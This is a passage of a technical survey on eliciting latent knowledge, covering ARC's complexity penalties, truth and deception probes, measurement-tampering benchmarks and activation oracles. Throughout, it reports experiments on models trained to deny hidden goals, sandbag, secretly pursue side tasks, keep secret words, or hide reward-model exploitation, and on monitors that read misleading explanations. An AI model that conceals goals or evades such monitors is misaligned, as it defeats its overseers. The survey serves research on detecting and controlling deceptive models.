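With the larger predictor, the penalty favors the translator over the plain simulator, even though the translator is more than twice as complex. With the 18-bit predictor, there is too little to save. (A real predictor would also need a distribution over starting positions, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this removes the problem.)

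The last row describes a worse counterexample, found after ARC's report. A simulator that rejects every predictor below a certain size needs only a few bits to store that size. The search for $M'$ then finds nothing simpler than the real predictor, so the penalty favors this simulator even when the predictor is complex.

There are other ways to exploit the formula. A predictor that is certain nothing interesting ever happens could easily satisfy a reporter, so Christiano and colleagues would also have to check conditional probabilities. A reporter might also lower its penalty by making the search for $M'$ too difficult. Two prize entries tried to strengthen the penalty by extending it to reporters that are easy to adapt to many predictors. The Alignment Research Center answers with an obfuscated simulator, whose code is so scrambled that modifying it would be as hard as learning a new one.

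### Repairing the penalty with circuit size

A later proposal, the circuit distillation prior, counts logic gates and replaces the subtraction with a probability:

$$C^*(R)=c(R)-\log_2\Pr\big(M'=M\,\big|\,R\text{ works with }M'\big).$$

Here $c$ is the number of gates, and $M'$ is a predictor drawn at random from a prior in which a circuit with $k$ gates has probability about $2^{-k}$. The second term is the number of bits needed to single out the real predictor from those that suit the reporter. $C^*$ applies only to reporters that answer the training questions correctly and pass consistency checks.

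Checking the predictor's size no longer helps. There are about $2^{c(M)}$ predictors with the right size, so singling out the real one still takes about $c(M)$ bits. Checking individual gates does not help either, because each check saves about one bit and adds at least one gate. If the translator determines the whole predictor and the plain simulator depends only on the predictor's model of people, the translator has the lower penalty when

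$$c(R_{\text{direct}})<c(R_{\text{simulator}})+c(M_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $M_{\text{rest}}$ is the predictor without its model of people. Compared with a plain limit on circuit size, the translator gains an allowance of $c(M_{\text{rest}})$ gates.

Counting gates also makes ARC's counterexample less likely, because a circuit has no loops. The rules of the Game of Life take 18 bits to state, but a circuit that applies them needs separate gates for every cell at every step. The translator may need many gates too, so the inequality can still fail.

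A simulator could also regain some of its advantage by identifying the predictor with a check that uses far fewer gates than the predictor contains, for instance by testing the results of a few computations. The translator's allowance would then shrink to the size of that check. The proposal gives reasons to doubt that such a check exists but cannot rule it out. It suggests distilling one predictor into another as a starting point for an implementation but does not work out the details.

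### Random networks as a comparison

The specificity penalty resembles the comparison with a randomly initialized network that researchers made when probing ELMo. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this comparison as a formal hypothesis test. A sentiment probe scored above chance on a fully randomized BERT, so an above-chance score on the trained model does not by itself show that training produced the information. For probing, the test removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the measured effects. Researchers can also randomize a single block of the network or use a partly trained one to answer different questions.

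Comparisons between trained and randomized networks give different results depending on the method tested. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. Automatic scores for how well people could understand these features were similar for trained and randomized Pythia models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a network's raw dimensions for 175 features. It found none in randomized copies of two language models and 11 in a randomized copy of a third. The control in *Probe, Don't Prompt* uses no network and searches the text of the query for the source's name.

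These comparisons do not test specificity in ARC's sense, because researchers fit a new probe to each network, whereas ARC's penalty keeps the reporter fixed and changes the predictor. A trained probe moved to a random network without retraining would probably fail even if it had only learned to identify each word, because the random network encodes words differently. A closer test would change the rest of the network while keeping the words readable in the same way, just as ARC's argument keeps the encoding of the videos the same.

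Retraining a reporter on a randomized predictor could still give a useful warning, although this is an inference and not a published test. Suppose the observations remain readable and a new reporter of the same design answers the easy questions as well as the original. The design can then answer them without the predictor's knowledge, so the original reporter may be doing the same. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the original reporter might be translating what the predictor knows about the diamond, or it might be simulating people using the predictor's model of them, which randomization also destroys.

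## Experiments with small probes on language models

Experimenters can train a language model to answer wrongly in certain situations, then test a reporter against the true answers. The early experiments of this kind used linear probes, so they show what a small reporter can do. Several studies from 2026 also vary the size of the probe.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which they call "quirky", to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model judges whether a sum is right, but uses a faulty rule for adding when "Bob" is in the prompt.

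They then trained probes on the models' internal states, using correct labels and only "Alice" prompts, and tested them on "Bob" prompts. In a harder version, they also trained on easy questions (short numbers, for addition) and tested on difficult ones. This matches ARC's baseline strategy.

All the probes were linear. The simplest, difference in means, subtracts the average state for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as its weights. The others included logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis (which also corrects for correlations among the numbers in the state) and two methods that need no labels. Logistic regression on contrast pairs uses each question twice, once with each possible answer attached.

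Success is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}}(\text{Bob})-\text{AUROC}_{\text{output}}(\text{Bob})}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{output}}(\text{Alice})-\text{AUROC}_{\text{output}}(\text{Bob})},$$

where "output" is the model's own answer. With invented numbers, if the model's answers score 0.95 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob, a probe that scores 0.80 for Bob recovers 75%.

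The published figures come from two versions of the paper. The December 2023 version covered only arithmetic. Difference in means generalized best, and a detector that flags unusual internal activity caught untruthful answers with an AUROC above 0.99. The version presented at the COLM conference in 2024 has 12 datasets. There, logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering 89% of the gap, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. The detector's AUROC was 0.95.

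These results show that a small probe trained on easy cases can report the truth when the model's output is false. They do not show that the probe succeeded because it was small, since the study did not compare it with a larger one. When "Alice" is in the prompt, two features fit the labels equally well: whether the statement is true, and whether the model is about to call it true. A linear probe can track either. The probes that sometimes tracked the output were on late layers, so the choice of layer separated the two features, and a tighter limit on capacity would not have separated them.

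The set-up was also favorable in a way that a SmartVault would not be. Fine-tuning rewarded the models for giving the true answer whenever they saw "Alice", so they had a reason to keep that answer easy to reach. And because Alice is always right, a probe that learned "what Alice would say" would score exactly as well as one that learned the truth. (Both points are inferences from the design.)

### Contrast-consistent search

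*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), one of the methods that don't use labels. CCS looks for a feature that behaves like truth, in that it holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation.

For each yes/no question, the researchers write one version that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no", and run the model on both. They subtract the average "yes" state from all the "yes" states and the average "no" state from all the "no" states, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives the two versions the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average of

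$$\underbrace{\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min(p^+,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could output 0.5 for every input. Swapping all the answers leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to decide afterwards which side means "true".

Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. It stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to give wrong answers. These results made CCS look promising for ELK, because it uses no human labels and so can't learn human errors from them.

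Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimise the loss by tracking many properties other than truth. For any yes/no property $g$ of the questions, with values 1 and 0, a probe that outputs $p^+=g$ and $p^-=1-g$ has zero loss, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The property could be whether the question is about a film, or whether someone has pasted the word "banana" after it.

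Researchers tested small probes by adding distractions to the prompts. When they ended each prompt with one of two irrelevant words, the probe could end up sorting the prompts by that word. When they added a character's opinion about whether a film review was positive, the probe could end up reporting that opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Canavan and colleagues found the same weakness in newer methods in their experiments with added remarks.

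The proof allows the probe to be any function, whereas a linear probe can use only properties that a weighted sum can pick out from the states. Low capacity therefore rules out most of the bad solutions, but not the prominent ones, such as a character's opinion stated in the prompt. If a model stores someone's belief in an easily readable form, a small probe may report that belief, just as a reporter could read the neuron for what a person thinks about the diamond. Making the probe smaller will not prevent this unless the truth is even easier to read.

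### Measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments closest to the SmartVault, using four text datasets they built for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example describes a situation and comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In one dataset, as in ARC's story, the outcome is that a diamond is still in its vault. A language model learns to predict the measurements from the text. The task is then to take the examples where every measurement is positive and separate the real successes from the cases of sensor tampering.

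These test cases allow an unusually clean comparison with ELK, because a reporter that relied only on the measurements would give them all the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. A higher AUROC has to come from what the model has computed about the situation.

Experimenters have a trusted set of examples without tampering, for which the measurements are correct, and a larger untrusted set. Tampering sometimes fools only some of the sensors, and the resulting disagreement marks an example as suspicious without anyone labeling it. The SmartVault might not provide this hint, because a thief who always fools every sensor would leave no disagreements to learn from. The techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

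### A larger probe for factual correctness

These studies did not compare probe sizes. Most of the studies that do are from 2026, and their results disagree. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, report a gain from extra capacity. They had three small language models answer trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to classify whether that word was appropriate. They appended "True" to half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, and "False" to the rest, so features such as the length of an answer are useless by themselves.

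The larger probe has three hidden layers. On Gemma 2 2B, whose states have 2,304 numbers, that comes to about 609,000 parameters, against 2,305 for a linear probe. All probes trained on one dataset, TriviaQA, and then faced two others without retraining. HaluEval is a test of factual errors, and PopQA asks about obscure people and things. The table gives AUROC for the larger probe and for the best of three linear ones:

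| Model | TriviaQA: larger | Linear | HaluEval: larger | Linear | PopQA: larger | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The larger probe does better in five of the six comparisons on new datasets. In the sixth, it scores 0.10 lower than difference in means, the simplest probe.

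The labeling scheme gives the larger probe an advantage that has little to do with how the model represents correctness. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $t$ be 1 for "True" and −1 for "False". The label is the product $ct$. Suppose the model's state holds $c$ and $t$ as separate features. A linear probe can only compute $\alpha c+\beta t$, so it does no better than chance, while a network with a hidden layer can multiply the two. The linear probes beat chance, so the states must already contain some trace of the product. Still, part of the gap between the probes may arise because the larger one does a multiplication that the model had not done.

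A probe that multiplies by $t$ itself is learning the task, which is a known problem when the goal is to measure the representation. This matters less for a reporter, because multiplying by $t$ gives the probe no information about whether the answer is correct, and it still has to get $c$ from the model.

Changing the labels made at least as much difference as changing the probe. Bhandari and colleagues trained the same kind of network in the usual way, to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. On Gemma, this probe scored slightly higher on TriviaQA (0.77) but much lower on HaluEval (0.65) and PopQA (0.54), presumably because it had learned cues specific to TriviaQA. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two probes also used different tokens.

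### Where extra capacity did not help

Results for lies were less encouraging. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several probes on simple lies, supplementing a benchmark's own training data with 1,000 examples from the DolusChat dataset. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie, such as a model hiding a user's gender or denying that it has hazardous knowledge. One of the probes was a linear probe with products of pairs of features added, which gave it a limited ability to combine features.

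On Mistral Small 24B, this quadratic probe had an average AUROC of 0.42, below logistic regression at 0.47. On Gemma 2 27B it scored higher than logistic regression, 0.54 to 0.49. All four figures are close to chance or below it. Probes trained on labels from each test set averaged 0.93 on Mistral and 0.77 on Gemma, though the comparison is only approximate because these probes read the model's state after a follow-up question. Information about the lies was available, but neither the quadratic probe nor logistic regression found it when trained on other lies.

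When Mistral falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, logistic regression scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at another. Reversing the first probe's answers would give 0.86, so its direction separated the two classes well but had the wrong sign. More capacity would be the wrong remedy, because only labels from the new situation could reveal this error.

The amount of training data may account for some of the disagreement. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias with 300 examples in each of 72 settings. A small network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and its median result was 0.015 lower. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 640,000 training pairs, enough for a larger probe to learn more than noise.

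Probes can also gain capacity by reading more of the text. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, while a mean-pooled linear probe weights them equally. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two at detecting high-stakes conversations, rather than deception. The attention probe scored slightly higher on familiar data (0.996 versus 0.993) and slightly lower on a new dataset (0.755 versus 0.774). Probes that read only the last token scored about 0.69 on the new dataset, so reading every token mattered far more there than learning how to weight them.

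*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a model whose hidden trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from random ones. The paper proves that a large probe can memorize the training cases but cannot do better than guessing on new ones. This is a worst-case result of the kind ARC looks for, and it gives little information about simpler triggers.

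### Larger probes on agents

The strongest case for capacity comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, in some of which a language model states something that contradicts the earlier conversation, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They then tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which agents work on a task for a user and some secretly pursue a second task.

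After each action, the experimenters appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for a "yes" and a "no". All the probes read six layers. With Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, as the agent, they did as follows:

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, each layer separately | 43,000 | 0.89 |
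| One hidden layer | One token, each layer separately | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Covariance | All tokens of the last exchange, layers together | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | All tokens of the last exchange, layers together | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

The covariance probe summarizes how features vary together across tokens. It has half as many parameters as the network with one hidden layer and still does better, so the number of parameters can't explain the ranking. The two best probes both use more of the model's state. Tuning may also explain some of the middle probe's deficit. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose its training settings on another model, and different settings would have raised its validation AUROC on Kimi K3 from 0.917 to 0.946.

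When the agents were the larger Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, all four probes scored within 0.05 of one another, so a linear probe with a few tens of thousands of parameters did nearly as well as a transformer with millions.

The experimenters chose to train all four probes without weight decay based on held-out transcripts from the same collection as the training data. Like ARC's easy questions, such transcripts can't show which probe will generalize differently elsewhere, so the choice is weak evidence against regularization. More data of the same kinds did improve transfer to the agents, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the full 153,000 examples.

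### Fewer directions instead of fewer parameters

A linear probe can also be too flexible, because it may use any direction in the model's state. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. They first reduced the states to their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Then they searched for a small subset of these components that would let a probe transfer well. They always fit the probe's weights to the role-play data, but the search used labels from the new task.

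| AUROC on new task | All directions | Chosen with labels from the new task | Chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging (hiding an ability) | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The successful subsets had about 15 components for insider trading and 14 for sandbagging. Keeping the same number of components but choosing those with the largest variance worked much worse, so success depended on which components were kept, not just on how few there were.

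The search gives the probe only about 55 bits of information, since there are about $4.4\times10^{16}$ ways to choose 14 components from 100. (This calculation is not in the paper.) For a reporter, even those 55 bits would have to come from cases where people know that the camera image is false. The last column shows a method that doesn't need such cases. A language model looked at examples of what each component responds to and judged whether the component would generalize. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

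Limiting the directions a probe can use can also hurt its performance. Bhandari and colleagues retrained their larger probe on only the strongest directions in Gemma's states. With 64 directions, it kept 85% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on the obscure questions of PopQA. With 16, it kept 72% on TriviaQA and 75% on HaluEval, but no longer reliably beat chance on PopQA. Testing only on data like the training set would have made the smaller probe's loss in performance look minor.

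*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 linear deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). The training data, the layer and the way of combining tokens each mattered less. Because every probe was linear, the study doesn't show how much capacity matters compared with these factors.

### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

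The training labels in *Telling FIBS* depend only on the transcript, so a careful reader can check them. This makes the training set a fair counterpart to ARC's easy questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify, so the study is relevant to the human simulator as well as to reporter capacity.

One test used eight models with a hidden goal that they deny having. Other researchers had fine-tuned seven of them, and the experimenters trained the eighth. The same denial is a lie from a model that has the goal and honest from one that does not, so a probe that had learned to judge transcripts as a reader would could not tell the two apart. The transformer probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. By model, its AUROC for separating false denials from honest ones was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last,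 which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose.

This is good evidence that a probe with millions of parameters, trained on cases people can check, does not necessarily learn to simulate the people who check them. But the knowledge was not hard to extract. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny the goal worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The test therefore doesn't show what the probe would do if the model's knowledge were hard to translate into human terms, which is the case that worries ARC.

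A second test used politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, so extra capacity could barely improve the scores. In a third test, a hint in the prompt led models to abandon an answer they otherwise gave ten times out of ten. The covariance and transformer probes consistently outperformed the other two on this test.

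Linear probes have done worse on lies that flatter the user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies. In models without chat training, the directions for sycophancy and for the other types of truth were more alike, and probes transferred between them much better. Chat training apparently made these directions less alike, so a probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next even if the probe's capacity stays the same.

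The most awkward result for anyone hoping to use a probe as a truth detector comes from a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. When the system prompt says that the user is a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free-tier users. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. When free-tier users asked about the same goal, it flagged 2% of the model's denials, the same rate as for honest answers.

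The model's weights are the same in both cases, and they still contain the behavior. The experimenters suggest that the "free-tier" persona may in some sense believe that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe accurately reads the belief of whichever character the model is playing, but a user who wants to know what the model will do for other customers gets the wrong answer.

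## Language models as reporters

ARC's reporter has to answer any question a person asks, whereas a probe answers only the question it was trained to answer. The closest thing to ARC's reporter that researchers have built is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers in words. These language models are also the reporters with the most capacity, usually with billions of parameters, while even large probes have only millions. The model whose activations they read is called the target model in this literature, and it corresponds to ARC's predictor.

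### How an Activation Oracle works

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They gave a target model a control prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how another language model wrote the control prompts and a question and answer about each. Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned a decoder to produce those answers from the activations.

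Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a much wider range of questions. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target model, usually with a small set of extra weights that training adjusts. It answers a question in four steps:

1. The target model processes a text, and the experimenters record its activations $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at one layer.
2. They write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
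3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}.$$

4. The oracle's remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.

Step 3 scales the vector to the same length as the activation it is added to, so one oracle can read vectors from different layers.

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
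|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the recorded tokens |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, on seven datasets (is this statement true?) |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers to the LatentQA questions |

The oracle trains only on activations from the original target model. The tests use copies of that model fine-tuned to hold new facts or secrets, which appear neither in the input text nor in the oracle's training. Karvonen and colleagues also held out seven other classification datasets from training. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

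### Secrets that a model does not state

In the Taboo test, each of 20 target models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the target model decodes a hidden instruction and follows it without revealing it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. It matched or beat the best prompting-only method on two of the three kinds of secret tested, and did worse on the third.

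Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) got much higher scores in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using Taboo models they built from Qwen3-8B. Their ordinary oracle named the exact word 93% of the time while the model was giving hints. Because the hints themselves are evidence of the word, Bersia and Gaintseva also recorded activations while the model produced uninformative text. The oracle still recovered the word well from models that had learned to help the user guess, but less well from models that had learned to refuse.

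They then trained oracles on the secret-keeping models themselves, expecting them to become specialists. For the helpful models, the ordinary oracle named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside the specialist oracles, so these oracles had received the information but learned not to report it, possibly because a word present in every training example doesn't help distinguish one correct answer from another.

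Oracles also answer questions they can't answer reliably. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each Taboo question and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

### Training without known answers

Oracles need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two language models together. The verbalizer turns one activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Training minimizes

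$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The finished autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic's researchers tested an autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model (the system that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with access to the autoencoder identified the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any of its training data. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that its weights therefore contained implicit knowledge of the documents that describe the flaws. Some of the explanation may have come from that knowledge.

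Other experiments avoid this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes verbalizers trained on four ordinary models and applied unchanged to twelve copies with hidden words. The hidden word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizers' training contained no information about which word was hidden in each copy.

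The training objective does not require the text to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this. If the verbalizer consistently swaps the meanings of words and the reconstructor swaps them back, reconstruction is as good as before, but the text misleads anyone who reads it literally.

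### Answers from the text or from the reporter's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether verbalizers report anything that only the target model's internals could reveal. A verbalizer might instead recover the input text from the activations and answer from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion, or it might use facts it learned in its own training.

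They began with questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Averaged over six kinds of question, a Llama verbalizer trained on LatentQA data scored 0.64 when given the activations, and the ordinary model scored the same when given only the text and the question. For a Ministral model, the text-only approach scored higher, 0.68 to 0.61.

To measure how much of the input text the activations contain, the researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model. The average score was again 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score by text inversion alone, though the experiment doesn't prove that it does.

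Their remaining tests use PersonaQA, a collection of invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favorite food. The target model learns these facts through fine-tuning, but the verbalizer doesn't. Accuracy on country of origin was as follows:

| Facts the target model learned | Text only | Verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Similar attributes, shuffled between people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
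| Invented countries and foods | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalizer did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. On the shuffled version, its answers across the attributes matched the original values better than the shuffled values the target model had learned.

Li and colleagues also reversed the roles, pairing a verbalizer that had learned the invented facts with a target model that had not. The verbalizer averaged 0.27 over the six attributes, slightly above its 0.24 when both models had learned the facts. (The averages are calculated from the published scores.) Guessing accounts for part of both figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer was clearly giving answers that the target model had not learned.

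### Replies and stricter tests

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled PersonaQA test with their more broadly trained oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracle reached 35%. The oracle could not guess the answers from the names and had never seen the facts, so at least some of the information must have come from the activations. They also question how much information the activations contained. In a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%, and the target models themselves did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

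A direct test for text inversion keeps the words the same and changes the information available to the target model. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave a model logic and arithmetic problems, some complete and some missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fit both versions. They gave the oracle only the activations over those phrases and asked it whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

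The same researchers asked oracles about politically sensitive topics that Qwen models often refuse to discuss. The oracles sometimes revealed more when given no activations. They had inherited the facts from Qwen, and their training had apparently weakened Qwen's tendency to withhold them. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, therefore treats both text inversion and the oracle's own knowledge as confounds.

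Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the answers. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything, but they give "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test for flattery, one oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't explain all the negative results, since Jakkli and colleagues also used AUROC in their flattery test and got 0.60. Jakkli and colleagues did find one case that text inversion can't explain, in which they pushed the target model slightly towards talking like a pirate and the oracle detected it before a reader of the output could.

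Another reply is to train oracles on questions that the text doesn't answer. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.24 to 0.31. Using more layers and making other changes raised it to 0.44. Even with further training on narrow tasks, the oracles never did better than simple linear probes.

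*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) handles the oracle's own knowledge differently. The verbalizer writes its description before anyone asks a question, so people can check what came from the activation and what a second model added when it answered.

### Who reads the text matters

The accuracy of a text-only baseline depends on the model reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. They gave it either the text itself or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations from Qwen3-8B's own reading of that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for nearly all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

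Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. The information that looked like latent knowledge was therefore in the text, but Qwen could not use it when asked directly. The activations added much more usable information for a reader like Qwen than for one like Claude Opus 4.8. For ELK, the relevant baseline is how well a person does with the observations.

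Denamganaï compared several readers on the same task. A judge has to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of similar false ones, using the transcript, an autoencoder's explanation or an oracle's answer. Some accounts look more plausible than others whatever the evidence, so the score starts from a floor, which is the judge's performance when the evidence is shuffled:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}.$$

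A judge who scores 0.60 with shuffled evidence and 0.70 with the right evidence has a gain of 25%. The gain was 92% to 100% with the transcript, 19% with the oracle's answers, and, with the autoencoder's explanations, 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. The explanations showed which conversation an activation came from, but they lost most of the details that separate a true account from a false one.

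When the transcript settles a question, no reader of activations can beat an ideal reader of the transcript, by the data-processing inequality. Denamganaï therefore added the question of whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which the transcript leaves open. A linear probe could detect this from the activations. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little of the information from any of the written readouts. This shows that a reader with billions of parameters can miss information that a linear probe detects. It doesn't show that small readers are better in general, because only the probe had training labels for this exact question.

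### How these controls compare with control tasks

Hewitt and Liang's control task would reveal little about an oracle. A model with billions of parameters can easily memorize random labels, so its selectivity would be low whether or not it reads the activations. Random labels also wouldn't show whether an oracle that names a country's currency had already learned it. The comparison below is an inference from the experiments' designs.

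| Control | What the experimenters change | Result expected of a reporter that reads the target's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The labels in the reporter's training | Low score on random labels |
| Text-only baseline | Text replaces the activations | Higher score with activations |
| Shuffled PersonaQA | The facts the target model learns | High score on the shuffled facts |
| Same words, different knowledge | The context before the words | Different answers |
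| No activations, or the wrong ones | The reporter's input | Lower score |

Like a control task, shuffled PersonaQA uses arbitrary labels, but it assigns them to people's names rather than to word types. The target model is trained on these labels and the reporter is not, so a high score is evidence that the reporter is reading the target model rather than memorizing the labels.

The text-only baseline has the same role as the observations in conditional probing. It can show that a reporter adds nothing to the text. A reporter that beats the baseline must be drawing on something besides the text, but this could still be its own knowledge or greater skill, so researchers also need a control like PersonaQA.

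Sensitivity to the predictor's state is not enough either. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state does. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider open. The answers therefore have to change in the right direction, and checking that requires true labels.

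### Why imitating people takes so little here

A language model trained on human writing already contains much of $H$, the human inference that a simulator needs. Training it as an oracle then adds $O$, the extraction of the observations, because in 60% of the training examples the correct answer is the words around the recorded activations. $C(O)+C(H)$ may be close to zero when measured as bits added to the starting weights. This calculation does not appear in any source, but it follows from how researchers build oracles.

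Translation may also need little capacity, since an oracle that begins as a copy of its target shares the target's representations. An oracle from a different model family lacks this advantage. Li and colleagues found that a Ministral verbalizer scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on Llama's activations, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) addresses this with one shared decoder and a separately trained adapter for each target model.

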